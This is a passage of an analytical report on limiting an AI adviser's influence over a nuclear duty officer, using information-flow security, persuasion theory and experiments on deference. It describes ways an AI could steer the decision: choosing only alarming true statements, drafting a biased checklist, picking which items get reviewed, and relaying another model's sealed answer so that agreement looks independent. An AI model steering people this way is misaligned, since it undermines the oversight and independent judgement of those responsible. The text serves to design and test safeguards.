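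If AI material has a single entry point, inspectors have only one thing to examine. A strict rule at the screen achieves little if the material also reaches the officer through summaries, chat messages and conversations. Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish the place in a program where an exception occurs from the route information takes through the system, and the centre's rule should specify both. Here the place is the field on the screen, and the route runs from the AI through that field to the sensor archive and then to the officer. If the field breaks, the officer still has S and can confirm an attack.

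Some checks have to come before the endorsement. Sabelfeld and Sands, for example, describe trusting data only after verifying a digital signature. The endorsement should also expire. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes software for AI agents in which a person's permission to send out sensitive data covers one exact item and one destination, works once, and leaves the data's labels unchanged. A similar permission for trust would stop a record number that counted in tonight's alert from automatically counting in tomorrow's. Zhang also keeps secrecy and trust separate, so permission to release sensitive data never makes untrusted data trusted.

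A rule that answers only some of the questions can fail badly. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log up to four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase. If the policy does not specify who chooses the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number. Similarly, an AI that may name one record per message, with no limit on messages, could select records across many messages to create any impression. The limit on named records therefore has to apply to the whole alert.

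Sabelfeld and Sands also propose that a permitted release should not hide other leaks. Even if the officer uses record 417 properly, a phone call in which a colleague repeated the model's verdict should still count as a leak.

### Letting the AI name a record

Sabelfeld and Myers introduced delimited release in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* to specify exactly what information may pass. The programmer names certain expressions, called escape hatches, and secrets may affect public output only through the values of those expressions. More precisely, if any two starting states differ only in their secrets and every escape hatch has the same value in both, the public output must also be the same.

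The condition carries over to trust. Let e(a) be the record number that appears in the AI message a, and let S now include the whole sensor archive. Then the requirement is:

If e(a) = e(a′), then D(S, a) = D(S, a′) for every S.

As with noninterference, the probabilities have to match if officers' responses vary.

Suppose a satellite has registered a flash and S is ambiguous. A message might read "Record 417 confirms a first strike" or "Record 417 suggests an exercise". Both name the same record, so D must be the same after either. Telling the officer to ignore the rest of the message would probably not ensure this, given the experiments on disregarding information. Software can ensure it by extracting the number and discarding the rest. The officer sees only "417", opens that record in the archive, finds a second satellite's reading of the same area, and weighs it with S.

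This guarantee holds however suggestible the officer is, because a person cannot react to wording they never see. It requires that the officer learn nothing about the message except the number. Even the time the AI took to write the message must be hidden, so the software should display the number at a fixed time.

The guarantee weakens as the escape hatch widens. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that if a program may release a scrambled copy of a secret that anyone could in principle unscramble, delimited release also allows it to release the secret itself. The same problem arises here if the AI may send too much through the record field. An AI that names one of 40 records has 40 possible messages. If it may list ten of the records in order, it has about three quadrillion, and it can arrange the records to suggest a story. Even a single record number can determine D if one record is alarming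 and another is not.

### Who can steer the exception

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification to stop attackers from exploiting permitted releases. They compared a passive attacker, who only watches, with an active one, who also alters untrusted data. As Sabelfeld and Sands state it, the condition requires that if a passive attacker cannot distinguish two states that differ only in their secrets, no active attacker can either.

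*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives a one-line program that fails robust declassification. It publishes u × s, where s is a secret number and u is an untrusted number that starts at zero. Someone who only watches sees zero, but an attacker who changes u to 1 sees the secret. At a warning centre, robust declassification would matter if an AI could affect which classified reports went to an ally. But the condition was meant to protect secrets, and D is not a secret.

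Many useful programs fail this condition. A password checker, for example, must let an untrusted guess affect what it reveals. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic therefore relaxed the condition in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*. Under qualified robustness, untrusted data may affect a release once the program has endorsed them. The condition is the same except that the test treats every endorsement as able to produce any value, and compares the sets of possible results.

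That would be a poor test of the officer. If the officer's endorsement could produce any value, both "confirmed" and "not confirmed" would be possible after every AI message. The test would then find no difference between messages, even for an officer who always followed the AI's recommendation. Sabelfeld and Sands found a related fault in programs, where the imagined values make unreachable code seem reachable and so hide a real leak.

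*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) addresses endorsement itself. In one example, Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but the system lets him submit "Alice's bid plus one", so he wins at the lowest possible price. The auctioneer's mistake is to endorse a bid that may contain information its sender could not see. Transparent endorsement rules this out, and nonmalleable information flow combines it with a form of robust declassification.

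Cecchetti and colleagues defined these conditions by comparing four runs of a program, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks. Kanniwadi and Myers give simpler definitions. Each requires that, for every attacker, some weaker attacker could cause the same trusted outputs and learn the same information.

| Condition | The weaker attacker | Can untrusted input affect a trusted output? |
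| --- | --- | --- |
| Noninterference | Learns nothing from the running program and changes nothing | No |
| Robust declassification | May read public data but changes nothing | No |
| Transparent endorsement | Learns nothing from the running program, and may replace untrusted data only with values of the attacker's own | Yes |
| Nonmalleable information flow | May read public data, and may replace untrusted data only with values of the attacker's own | Yes |

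In this version, robust declassification rules out useful advice because it allows the attacker to change nothing, including D. Transparent endorsement and nonmalleable information flow both leave room for advice, and nonmalleable information flow suits an adviser that keeps reading as events unfold. Neither condition limits how persuasive the advice is. Both permit an AI to write "first strike", because the AI is supplying a value of its own.

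They are relevant to this case when independent judgements need protecting. Suppose a rule lets an AI assessment count only if a second AI, working separately, agrees with it. If the second system can pass on the first one's sealed answer without being able to read it, as Bob did with Alice's bid, their agreement is worthless. Cecchetti and colleagues labelled each bid so that the other bidder could not build on it. A warning centre could label the two assessments in the same way.

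Kanniwadi and Myers also proved that, in a program that passes their checks, every attack has the same effect as one that acts only where the program endorses or declassifies something. An auditor can therefore concentrate on those places, which is a good reason for the program to have only one. An attacker may still choose the value that enters there, so it could be harmful.

### When the AI controls the endorsement

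Robust endorsement still lacks a satisfactory formal definition for systems that involve chance. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built a rule that enforces part of it into LLMbda, a small programming language for AI agents. LLMbda labels every value. It also labels the program's current position, to record whether untrusted data affected how the program got there. With 2 for trusted and 1 for untrusted, as in Biba's rules, the outcome of an endorsement is

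L(result) = min(L(target), L(position))

where the target is the level that the programmer asks for. An endorsement that the program reaches through an untrusted choice therefore leaves its result untrusted:

```
if model_says_urgent:          # untrusted condition
    item = endorse(record)     # item is still untrusted
```

This is so even if the record came straight from a radar.

An AI that decides what is urgent would break the rule in the same way. Suppose a warning centre tells its officer to review the urgent items and approve those that pass, and a language model marks which items are urgent. Because the model chose which items got a review, under LLMbda's rule the officer's approval could not make any of them trusted, even if the officer reviewed each one flawlessly. The centre could avoid this by selecting items with a fixed criterion, such as every record in which a sensor reading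 exceeds a set threshold.

An AI can influence the decision less obviously by drafting the review checklist. Its draft might include questions about whether the track matches a known missile and whether military radio traffic has increased, but none about whether the adversary has announced an exercise. An officer who answered every question honestly could then approve a claim that a better checklist would have stopped. An officer follows a checklist much as a computer follows a program, and Garby and colleagues' rule covers the software case. Code built from untrusted data runs in an untrusted position, so any endorsement inside it has no effect.

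The centre could ask experts to endorse the checklist beforehand, but the officer's approvals would then depend on that earlier endorsement. Garby and colleagues identify such chains as a weakness of their basic rule, because once one endorsement has removed the untrusted label, later ones regain their full power. Their stricter version permanently marks endorsed values and blocks the endorsement of anything that carries the mark. It would be simpler to have people write the checklist themselves.

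The rule also defeats the ordinary precaution of having software endorse the AI's record number only if it is on an approved list. The test reads untrusted data, so the endorsement has no effect. Garby and colleagues avoid this problem by endorsing a copy first, comparing the copy with a fixed list, and releasing it only if it matches. Their list must not change while the program runs. A live sensor archive would not strictly meet that requirement, because new records keep arriving, although the AI does not write them.

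LLMbda's main theorem about endorsement, which a proof checker has verified, shows that relabelling data as trusted cannot cause a secret to leak, but not that the data deserve trust. Garby and colleagues tested a banking agent written in LLMbda on tasks from AgentDojo. With one language model, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs when it could endorse data and 30 when it could not. With another, the figures were 31 and 26. The margins of error are too wide to tell how much endorsement helped.

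The agent endorsed some account numbers from files that an attacker might have altered. Garby and colleagues justify this by citing the user's instruction to pay the bill in the file, and write that the endorsement "records that delegated trust; it does not manufacture it". In a warning centre, too, someone with the authority to accept the risk has to take responsibility for the rule.

### When every statement is true

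Another possible rule is that a claim in A may count only after someone has checked it against a trusted source. This would be worth doing because comparing the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship with the cargo manifest, for example, might have exposed the error before the report circulated. But verification removes only false statements, so the AI can still choose which true ones the officer sees.

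Suppose S is ambiguous and the AI presents the four statements on the left below. The officer checks them all against trusted records, and they are all true.

| True statement that the AI presents | True statement that it leaves out |
| --- | --- |
| Crews at two missile bases returned early from leave | The same crews did so before last year's exercise |
| Coded military radio traffic doubled overnight | It doubled on the first night of the last three exercises |
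| Three submarines left port this week | Three others returned to port on the same day |
| The adversary closed the airspace near a launch site | It announced the closure a month ago, with the dates of an exercise |

Suppose the officer starts with a 10 per cent probability of an attack, or odds of one to nine. Each statement on the left doubles the odds, and each on the right halves them. Verification would approve a briefing that contained all eight statements, only the left column or only the right. The officer's estimate would stay at 10 per cent after reading all eight, but would rise to 64 per cent (odds of 16 to nine) after reading only the left column and fall to 0.7 per cent after reading only the right.

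A model whose developers rewarded it for spotting signs of attack might pick the left column without intending to mislead anyone, because those statements look most relevant. Delimited release has the same gap, since an AI restricted to naming records can still name only the alarming ones.

One remedy is to show the officer more records than the AI selects. Whenever the AI named a record, the archive could also display other records about the same place from the past month, which would have included the airspace announcement. But an officer who needs half a minute per record can read only 16 in eight minutes, so someone or something has to choose which 16. A fixed rule could choose them all, but the centre could then no longer use the AI to find the one record that matters.

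A compromise would give the AI one of the 16 places. If the other 15 records left the odds at one to nine, a probability of 10 per cent, and the AI's choice could at most double or halve those odds, the probability would stay between about 5 and 18 per cent. Real officers may not weigh evidence so neatly, so the centre would have to measure the effect.

### Accounting rules and classified networks

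David Clark and David Wilson set out a rule for upgrading unverified data in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), with mainly business records in mind. Their model separates protected data, such as account balances, from all other data, such as figures a clerk types in. Unverified data can become protected data only through a certified procedure, which must turn every input into valid data or reject it. The person who certifies a procedure may not also run it.

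This rule would work well for record numbers, because an engineer could certify software that rejects any number without a matching record. The rule would work badly for a claim such as "the adversary is preparing a first strike", because nobody has a procedure that can validate it in eight minutes.

Accountants also have a check against omissions that is unavailable to intelligence officers. If a clerk leaves out one side of a transaction, the books do not balance, and Clark and Wilson's model includes procedures that check for such inconsistencies. An intelligence briefing has no totals to balance, so this kind of check would not detect that the AI had left out the announcement of an exercise.

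Classified computer networks rely on people for a similar check. On some networks, staff must treat every file as secret if any data there are secret, because the computer could have mixed secret material into an ordinary file. A person must review and approve an unclassified file before it can move to a less protected network. This is declassification rather than endorsement, but it also depends on a human reviewer, so its failures are instructive.

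Reviewers can miss information that is in the file but not visible on the page. In 2005 the US-led command in Iraq published a report on the death of Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer whom US soldiers had shot at a checkpoint. Staff had covered the classified passages with black boxes, but readers recovered the text by copying and pasting it. The report went to the public rather than to another network, but its reviewers also had to make sure the file contained no secrets.

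Reviewers can approve every item separately and still release a secret, because facts that are harmless alone may reveal one in combination. Executive Order 13526 (2009), which sets US rules on classified information, allows officials to classify such a combination even when every item in it is unclassified. A warning centre needs a similar rule for deciding what AI material to trust, under which someone approves the AI's selection as a whole as well as each item.

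That review would be harder than searching the file for leaked secrets, even well-hidden ones, because the evidence that a selection misleads is in the records the AI left out. The reviewer would have to search the sensor archive without using the AI to decide where to look.

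## Measuring how much the advice changes the decision

An officer can follow every endorsement rule and still let one permitted record number determine D. A state that wants to keep the AI's influence below a stated amount therefore has to quantify that influence. Noninterference means the influence is zero. When it is above zero, an engineer can sometimes calculate an upper limit from what the AI is able to send, and a researcher can test how officers respond to different messages.

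### Counting bits

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures leaks instead of forbidding them. It treats a program as a channel that takes in a secret and produces output an observer can see, and it measures in bits how much the output reveals about the secret. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

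*Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) uses a password checker as an example. If the password is a random 64-bit string, checking one guess reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. If the attacker already had an even chance of guessing right, the check would reveal a full bit. A channel's capacity is the most it can reveal under any starting probabilities. For a program that makes no random choices, the capacity depends only on the number of possible outputs, so two outputs give one bit and four give two.

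Averages suit engineers who send many messages down the same line. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that they are less suitable when an adversary sees only one output, and adopts min-entropy leakage instead. As *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) explains, this measure compares an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after seeing the output. If the output raises the chance from 10 to 20 per cent, the ratio is two and the leakage is log₂ 2, or one bit.

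A nuclear decision also happens once, so the one-guess measure fits it better than an average. To apply it to trust, we treat A as the input and D as the output, and hold S fixed. The largest possible leakage, called the min-capacity, is then

log₂ (highest chance of "confirmed" + highest chance of "not confirmed"),

where each chance is the highest that any AI message can produce. With the invented figures for an ambiguous S, the officer confirms 65 per cent of the time after "first strike" and declines 80 per cent of the time after "exercise". The min-capacity is log₂ 1.45, or 0.54 bits.

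The influence in that example was 0.45, which is 1 less than 1.45 because the min-capacity of a yes-or-no decision always equals log₂(1 + ε), where ε is the largest influence that any pair of messages has. The older average measure gives the same officer a capacity of only about 0.16 bits, which sounds negligible even though the message changes the chance of confirmation by 45 percentage points.

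An AI adviser can control a decision completely while sending very little information. D has two possible values, so one bit is enough to settle it, and no adviser can send more than that. An officer who always obeys the AI when S is ambiguous receives exactly one bit. An auditor used to passwords may underestimate how much this matters, because an attacker who learns one bit of a 64-bit password still has 63 to guess. A supplier's promise that at most one bit of AI information reaches the decision would be true of any adviser, so it would not limit the AI's influence.

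### Contamination and suppression

Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* adapted these measures to trust. Its first measure, contamination, is the amount of untrusted information that reaches a trusted output, which is ordinary leakage with the labels reversed. For the duty officer, contamination is the average number of bits that D reveals about A to somebody who already knows S.

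They also measure suppression, the information that an output should contain but has lost. A screen that prints S in full and then adds A is contaminated but suppresses nothing, because the officer can still read all of S. A faulty screen that blanks half the sensor reports at random suppresses a great deal, even if no AI is involved. The later journal version, *Quantification of integrity* (2014), defines program suppression as the information about a program's correct output that attackers and programming errors destroy.

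Contamination alone can miss a dangerous adviser. If the AI writes "first strike" every night, its message never varies, so D reveals nothing about it and contamination is zero. Yet officers who believe the message will confirm every alert. Program suppression detects this, because D no longer distinguishes the alerts that deserved confirmation from those that did not. But program suppression would miss an officer who always did the opposite of what the sensors justified. It would be zero, because reversing D would recover the correct answer.

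Chothia, Novakovic and Singh built a tool that calculates contamination and suppression for programs in a small programming language. It can calculate them because a program's code determines the probability of every output, but the probabilities of an officer's decisions can be found only by testing.

### Restricting the adviser to a short list of messages

One useful ceiling needs very little knowledge of the officer. Let the AI choose from a fixed list of k messages, and write w(a) for the probability that an officer who reads message a wrongly confirms an attack, in some given kind of false alert. The average over the list is

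average = [w(a₁) + w(a₂) + … + w(aₖ)] / k.

Probabilities are never negative, so no single w(a) can be larger than the sum in the brackets, and that sum is k times the average. Therefore

worst w(a) ≤ k × average.

If k is 4 and the average is 1 in 10,000, the most misleading message causes a wrong confirmation at most 4 times in 10,000. The officer's error rate reaches this limit if three of the messages never mislead and the fourth causes every mistake. The same argument applies to the "always" half of surety, where w(a) is the probability of failing to confirm a real attack.

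The ceiling rises with the number of things the AI could send:

| What the AI may send | k | Ceiling if the average is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of four fixed phrases | 4 | 4 in 10,000 |
| One of 40 record numbers | 40 | 4 in 1,000 |
| One of four phrases every minute for eight minutes | 65,536 | None |
| Ten of 40 records, in order | About 3 quadrillion | None |
| A ten-word sentence from a vocabulary of 1,000 words | Up to 10³⁰ | None |

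In the last three rows, k times the average is greater than one. No probability can exceed one, so the ceiling places no limit on free text. This matters because people are swayed by more than facts. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on online survey experiments, concludes that people's approach to nuclear weapons in war depends heavily on context, cognition and personal idiosyncrasies. An AI that writes freely can choose the context in which it presents the facts.

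The ceiling also fails if testers take the average from a log of normal service, which weights each message by how often the AI sends it. They must weight every message equally. If the AI writes "first strike" in one message out of 1,000, that message could mislead officers one time in ten and the average across the log could still be only 1 in 10,000. The list of messages must also account for everything the officer can perceive, so the same phrase counts as a different message if it appears in an urgent font or arrives early.

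### How often an ideal reader can be persuaded

Economists have found an upper limit that does apply to free text, but it holds only if the reader is perfectly rational. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both the prosecutor and the judge know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run but must report its full result.

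A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt in 60 per cent of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 per cent are innocent and knowing why the prosecutor chose that investigation.

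No investigation can push the figure above 60 per cent. A rational reader's beliefs after each possible message, weighted by how often that message arrives, have to average out to the belief the reader started with. Say the duty officer starts with probability p that an attack is under way, and confirms only if the probability reaches a threshold t. Every confirmation then contributes at least t to the average, and the average is p:

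p ≥ t × P(confirm), so P(confirm) ≤ p / t.

For the judge, this gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. For an officer with p = 0.001 and t = 0.9, it gives 0.00111, so the officer would confirm an attack in at most about one alert in 900, however eloquent the AI is. At most a tenth of those confirmations would be wrong, so the officer would wrongly confirm an attack no more than about once in 9,000 alerts.

This ceiling still holds when the AI chooses which true statements to report, provided that the officer knows how it chooses them. If the AI reports four alarming facts, the ideal officer considers how often it would have found four such facts on a night with no attack.

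The ceiling does not limit the influence of any one message, though. The AI could send a message that raises the ideal officer's belief to 0.9 on one alert in 900 and an innocuous message on the rest. The officer would always confirm after the first and never after the second, so the influence of that pair is 1. The ceiling is also much looser when it matters most. Once a satellite has registered a flash and p has risen to 10 per cent, the same threshold lets the AI cause a confirmation in up to 11 per cent of such alerts.

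### When the reader trusts the alarm too much

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the reader understands how the sender produces information, and that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. An officer who reads a language model's assessment has neither guarantee. If the officer misjudges the model's reliability even slightly, the ceiling on the model's influence no longer holds.

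An AI alarm might, for example, detect 99 per cent of attacks. The officer believes it goes off in 1 in 10,000 alerts without an attack, but the true rate is 1 in 100. If p = 0.001, a million alerts include 1,000 attacks, and the alarm detects 990 of them. The officer expects about 100 false alarms, and so estimates the probability of an attack after an alarm at 990 / 1,090, or 91 per cent. This exceeds the 90 per cent threshold, so the officer confirms.

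In fact there are 9,990 false alarms. The officer confirms 10,980 times in a million, or about 1.1 per cent, which is ten times the supposed ceiling. Only 9 per cent of the confirmations are correct. An officer who knew the true false-alarm rate would put the probability of an attack after an alarm at 9 per cent, and would never confirm on the alarm alone.

The officer made no arithmetic errors. An adversary could create such a gap between the officer's beliefs and the model's actual error rate by feeding the model forged inputs, and a supplier could create one by updating the model, without changing how the assessments read. A claim based on the persuasion ceiling therefore needs evidence about the officer's beliefs as well as the model's error rate.

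### Randomising the message

The surest way to find out how much A changes D is to change A and see what happens. Influence is a causal quantity, and service records cannot supply it, because a working model will write "first strike" mostly when the sensors look bad too. An exercise can break that link:

1. The organisers prepare a sensor report S and two or more AI messages that could plausibly accompany it.
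2. A computer chooses which message each officer receives, at random and without regard to who the officer is. Some officers receive no message.
3. The officers decide, without knowing that chance determined what they read.
4. The organisers compare how often each group confirmed.

Because the officers are assigned to groups at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the message. If 65 of 100 officers confirm after "first strike" and 20 of another 100 after "exercise", the estimated influence is 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.57. This result would easily refute a claim that the influence is at most 0.1.

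Supporting a small limit on the AI's influence takes many more officers. If officers confirm about 20 per cent of the time whatever the AI writes, roughly 120 in each group would give a margin of error of 0.1, but a margin of 0.01 would take about 12,300 in each group. The comparison also measures the average effect across officers. If half of them always followed the AI and the other half always did the opposite, both groups would confirm half the time and the estimate would be zero, even though the message had determined every decision.

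Researchers often report simpler measures. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people changed their first answer to match the AI's. This is easy to record, but it includes some people who would have changed their answer on a second look anyway, and it misses cases where the advice stopped an officer from having second thoughts. A group that gets a second look without advice would show how often people change their answers anyway.

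### What experiments have found

The experiment most like the duty officer's problem dates from the time of GPT-4 and produced a large effect. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis in which 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 warning indicators and had 105 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive strike. In the last one, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but what seemed to be an AI gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

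Among people whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis. The percentages are consistent with groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, so the 23-point gap between the first two could plausibly be as small as 5 points or as large as 41. Most participants had no relevant expertise. Nobody received the same warning from a human, so the experiment cannot show whether it mattered that the warning came from an AI.

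More recent work with military participants has mostly found less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had ten seconds or less to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

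The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 counted trials (3.9 per cent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent) for the public. These totals include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Officers at a warning centre may therefore respond more to a certificate of testing than to a label that identifies text as AI-written.

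Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of counted trials, which they treat as a sign of distrust. The figure probably exaggerates that distrust. The number of counted trials is close to the number of all the easier trials with AI advice, so the rejections seem to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets did much better in the practice rounds.

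An Israeli study with a cleaner comparison did find distrust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a rebuilt interface of a real AI targeting system. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that giving participants more detail removed the gap.

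This finding only compares two advisers who deliver similar information, and both might sway the decision a great deal. An officer who trusts an AI slightly less than a colleague could still confirm an attack because of what the AI wrote. The result about detail also matters for a state that wants to limit the AI's influence, because explanations intended to help officers scrutinise the AI can also make them readier to act on its advice.

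In a 2024 Australian experiment, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 short films and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Some films carried labels that imitated an AI's identification of objects, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

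That does not show that the influence was zero. For the sharper films in the first series, the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels could have raised the odds of a right decision to about one and a half times the average. The organisers had also warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and the trainees could see the rifle or camera for themselves, whereas a duty officer cannot directly observe what an adversary intends.

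These differences probably explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. The Australians could check the AI with their own eyes and had reason to doubt it, while Tao's first group had just watched their AI succeed four times. An AI adviser that reached a warning centre would presumably have a good record, and its most valuable advice would concern things officers could not check in eight minutes. Both seem likely to increase its influence.

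Real stakes may reduce the influence of advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes* (2026), civilians decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. In this experiment of 572 people, including the human advisers, neither kind of conversation changed what people did with the money. The result may not apply to an officer reading an ambiguous S, because people already know how they feel about giving to charity, while the officer has no settled answer.

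Other recent studies are relevant but do not measure influence. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examines what makes members of the US military trust AI in strategic decisions, but trust is an attitude and may not predict what they would do. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three AI models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, with no human reader to influence. The European Leadership Network (2026) came closer to the right setting with a workshop that used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis, including AI-assisted inputs. Its *Play to prevent* (2025) had already argued for experimental wargames to study how AI systems might change nuclear crises. None of these studies has given serving nuclear officers the same sensor report with randomly chosen AI messages.

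### Three thousand clean trials

Even a well-designed exercise needs a very large number of trials to show that a mistake is rare. If officers wrongly confirm an attack with probability r, the chance of seeing no wrong confirmation in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To exclude a rate above r with 95 per cent confidence, that chance has to be below 5 per cent:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / r.

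Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no wrong confirmations. If one occurs, the total rises to about 4,700. A centre with eight officers who each completed five trials a week would need a year and a half to finish the first 3,000, and a new version of the model could make the results obsolete before then.

The ceiling for a short list of messages does not reduce the number of trials needed. Testers need about 30,000 clean trials to show that the average over four messages is below 1 in 10,000, and about the same number in total to test each message separately against a limit of 4 in 10,000. With free text, they could not test every message. They could ask a hostile team to search for the most misleading one, but the result would show only that the worst message is at least as bad as the one the team found.

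Repeated trials with the same people provide less evidence than the formula assumes. If one officer in 20 is highly suggestible and confirms one false alert in ten, while the others confirm none, the overall rate is 1 in 200, five times the limit. If the organisers test 30 officers 100 times each, there is a 21 per cent chance that none is highly suggestible. In that case, they would record 3,000 trials without an error and approve a centre that exceeds the limit.

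Exercises also differ from real crises. Officers know that nobody will die, and they expect an exercise to contain attacks, so they start with a much higher p than on an ordinary night. If half the alerts in an exercise represent real attacks, the results show how officers respond when attacks are common. Tao lists reasons why the AI's influence might be larger or smaller in a real crisis. People may think harder when the stakes are high, but stress and time pressure impair judgement, and years of good experience with a system may build more trust than four practice rounds can.

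Exercises can still refute a claimed limit quickly. Ten wrong confirmations in 100 trials would be overwhelming evidence against a limit of 1 in 1,000, but 100 trials with no wrong confirmations would rule out only rates above about 3 per cent. A state that needs a limit far below 3 per cent would do better to derive it from the structure of the decision, such as a rule for counting votes, and use exercises to check the assumptions behind it.

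### Measuring harm instead of influence

A low limit on the adviser's influence also restricts good advice, such as a correct warning that an alarm is false. Jamroga and Tabatabaei suggest judging a flow of information by the damage it makes possible instead of by its size (*Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, 2016).

Their example is a bank that asks telephone customers for their mother's maiden name. If a customer publishes her grandmother's maiden name on a blog, information leaks but a thief can do nothing with it. If she publishes her mother's, the thief can get into the account. Both posts violate noninterference and leak the same number of bits, so distinguishing them requires measuring what an attacker can do afterwards.

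Jamroga and Tabatabaei call a system effectively secure if the attacker has no strategy guaranteed to defeat the system's goal. To test whether information flow causes a weakness, they compare the system with an idealised version that allows the same actions but blurs the attacker's observations just enough to satisfy noninterference. They prove that this version always exists and is unique. If the attacker can defeat the real system but not the idealised one, the flow of information is harmful.

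They wrote about secrets, but the comparison carries over to advice. The goal is surety in both halves: no confirmation without an attack, and no failure to confirm a real one. The attacker is whoever controls the AI's message, and the idealised version is the same warning centre with a blank page in place of A. Invented figures show what the comparison might find:

| What the officer reads with S | False alerts wrongly confirmed | Real attacks missed |
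| --- | --- | --- |
| A blank page | 2% | 10% |
| The AI's usual assessment | 1% | 4% |
| The most misleading assessment an attacker could write | 30% | 50% |

In normal service, this adviser halves the rate of false confirmations and more than halves the rate of missed attacks. An attacker who controls it can make false confirmations 15 times as common as they would be with a blank page. A state might accept the adviser if it were confident that nobody could tamper with the model or its inputs, and reject it otherwise. A single figure for influence would not distinguish the adviser's effect in normal service from its effect under an attacker's control.

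Yet this centre would count as secure under the original definition, which rules out only attacks that are certain to succeed. Here even the most misleading assessment often fails. An officer whom the AI could deceive 99 times in 100 would also meet the definition. For human readers, the definition has to use probabilities and limit how much the worst message can raise the chance of a wrong decision compared with a blank page.

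Measuring harm also requires knowing the right decision. The designer of an exercise knows it, at least when the scenario includes a definite attack or a definite false alarm. Influence can be measured without knowing the right decision, by comparing what officers do after each of two messages. A state could therefore limit harm where exercises have a clear answer, and keep a separate limit on influence for ambiguous reports on which its own experts disagree.

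## Arranging the decision so that a limit holds

If exercises can't establish a low enough limit on an AI adviser's influence, a state can set one by controlling who reads what, in which order, and whose verdicts count. The state still needs to know some error rates, but the critical ones are for people who have never seen the AI's message, so they stay valid when a supplier updates the model.

### Recording a judgement before opening the advice

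The cheapest arrangement changes only the order in which the duty officer reads S and A:

1. Software displays S and keeps A locked.
2. The officer records a verdict, a confidence score and the sensor readings behind them. "Cannot tell" is a permitted verdict.
3. The software stamps the entry with the time, seals it and opens A.
4. The officer may revise the verdict, but the form keeps both versions and asks for a reason.

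The sealed verdict, J, depends on S alone, so J(S, a) = J(S, a′) for every pair of messages a and a′, which means that J satisfies noninterference. Testimony recorded before exposure is easy to defend for the same reason, since what came later could not have affected it. The final decision, D, does not satisfy noninterference. Comparing D with J gives the state a record of every change of verdict that follows the AI's advice, but not of cases where the advice kept an officer from changing their mind.

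Forensic scientists use a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also restricts later changes to this analysis, and that examiners should document any they make. The FBI moved towards this order after it wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) links the reform to an inspector general's finding that examiners had reasoned circularly, letting the suspect's print guide what they saw in the crime-scene print.

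Experience does not remove the problem. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

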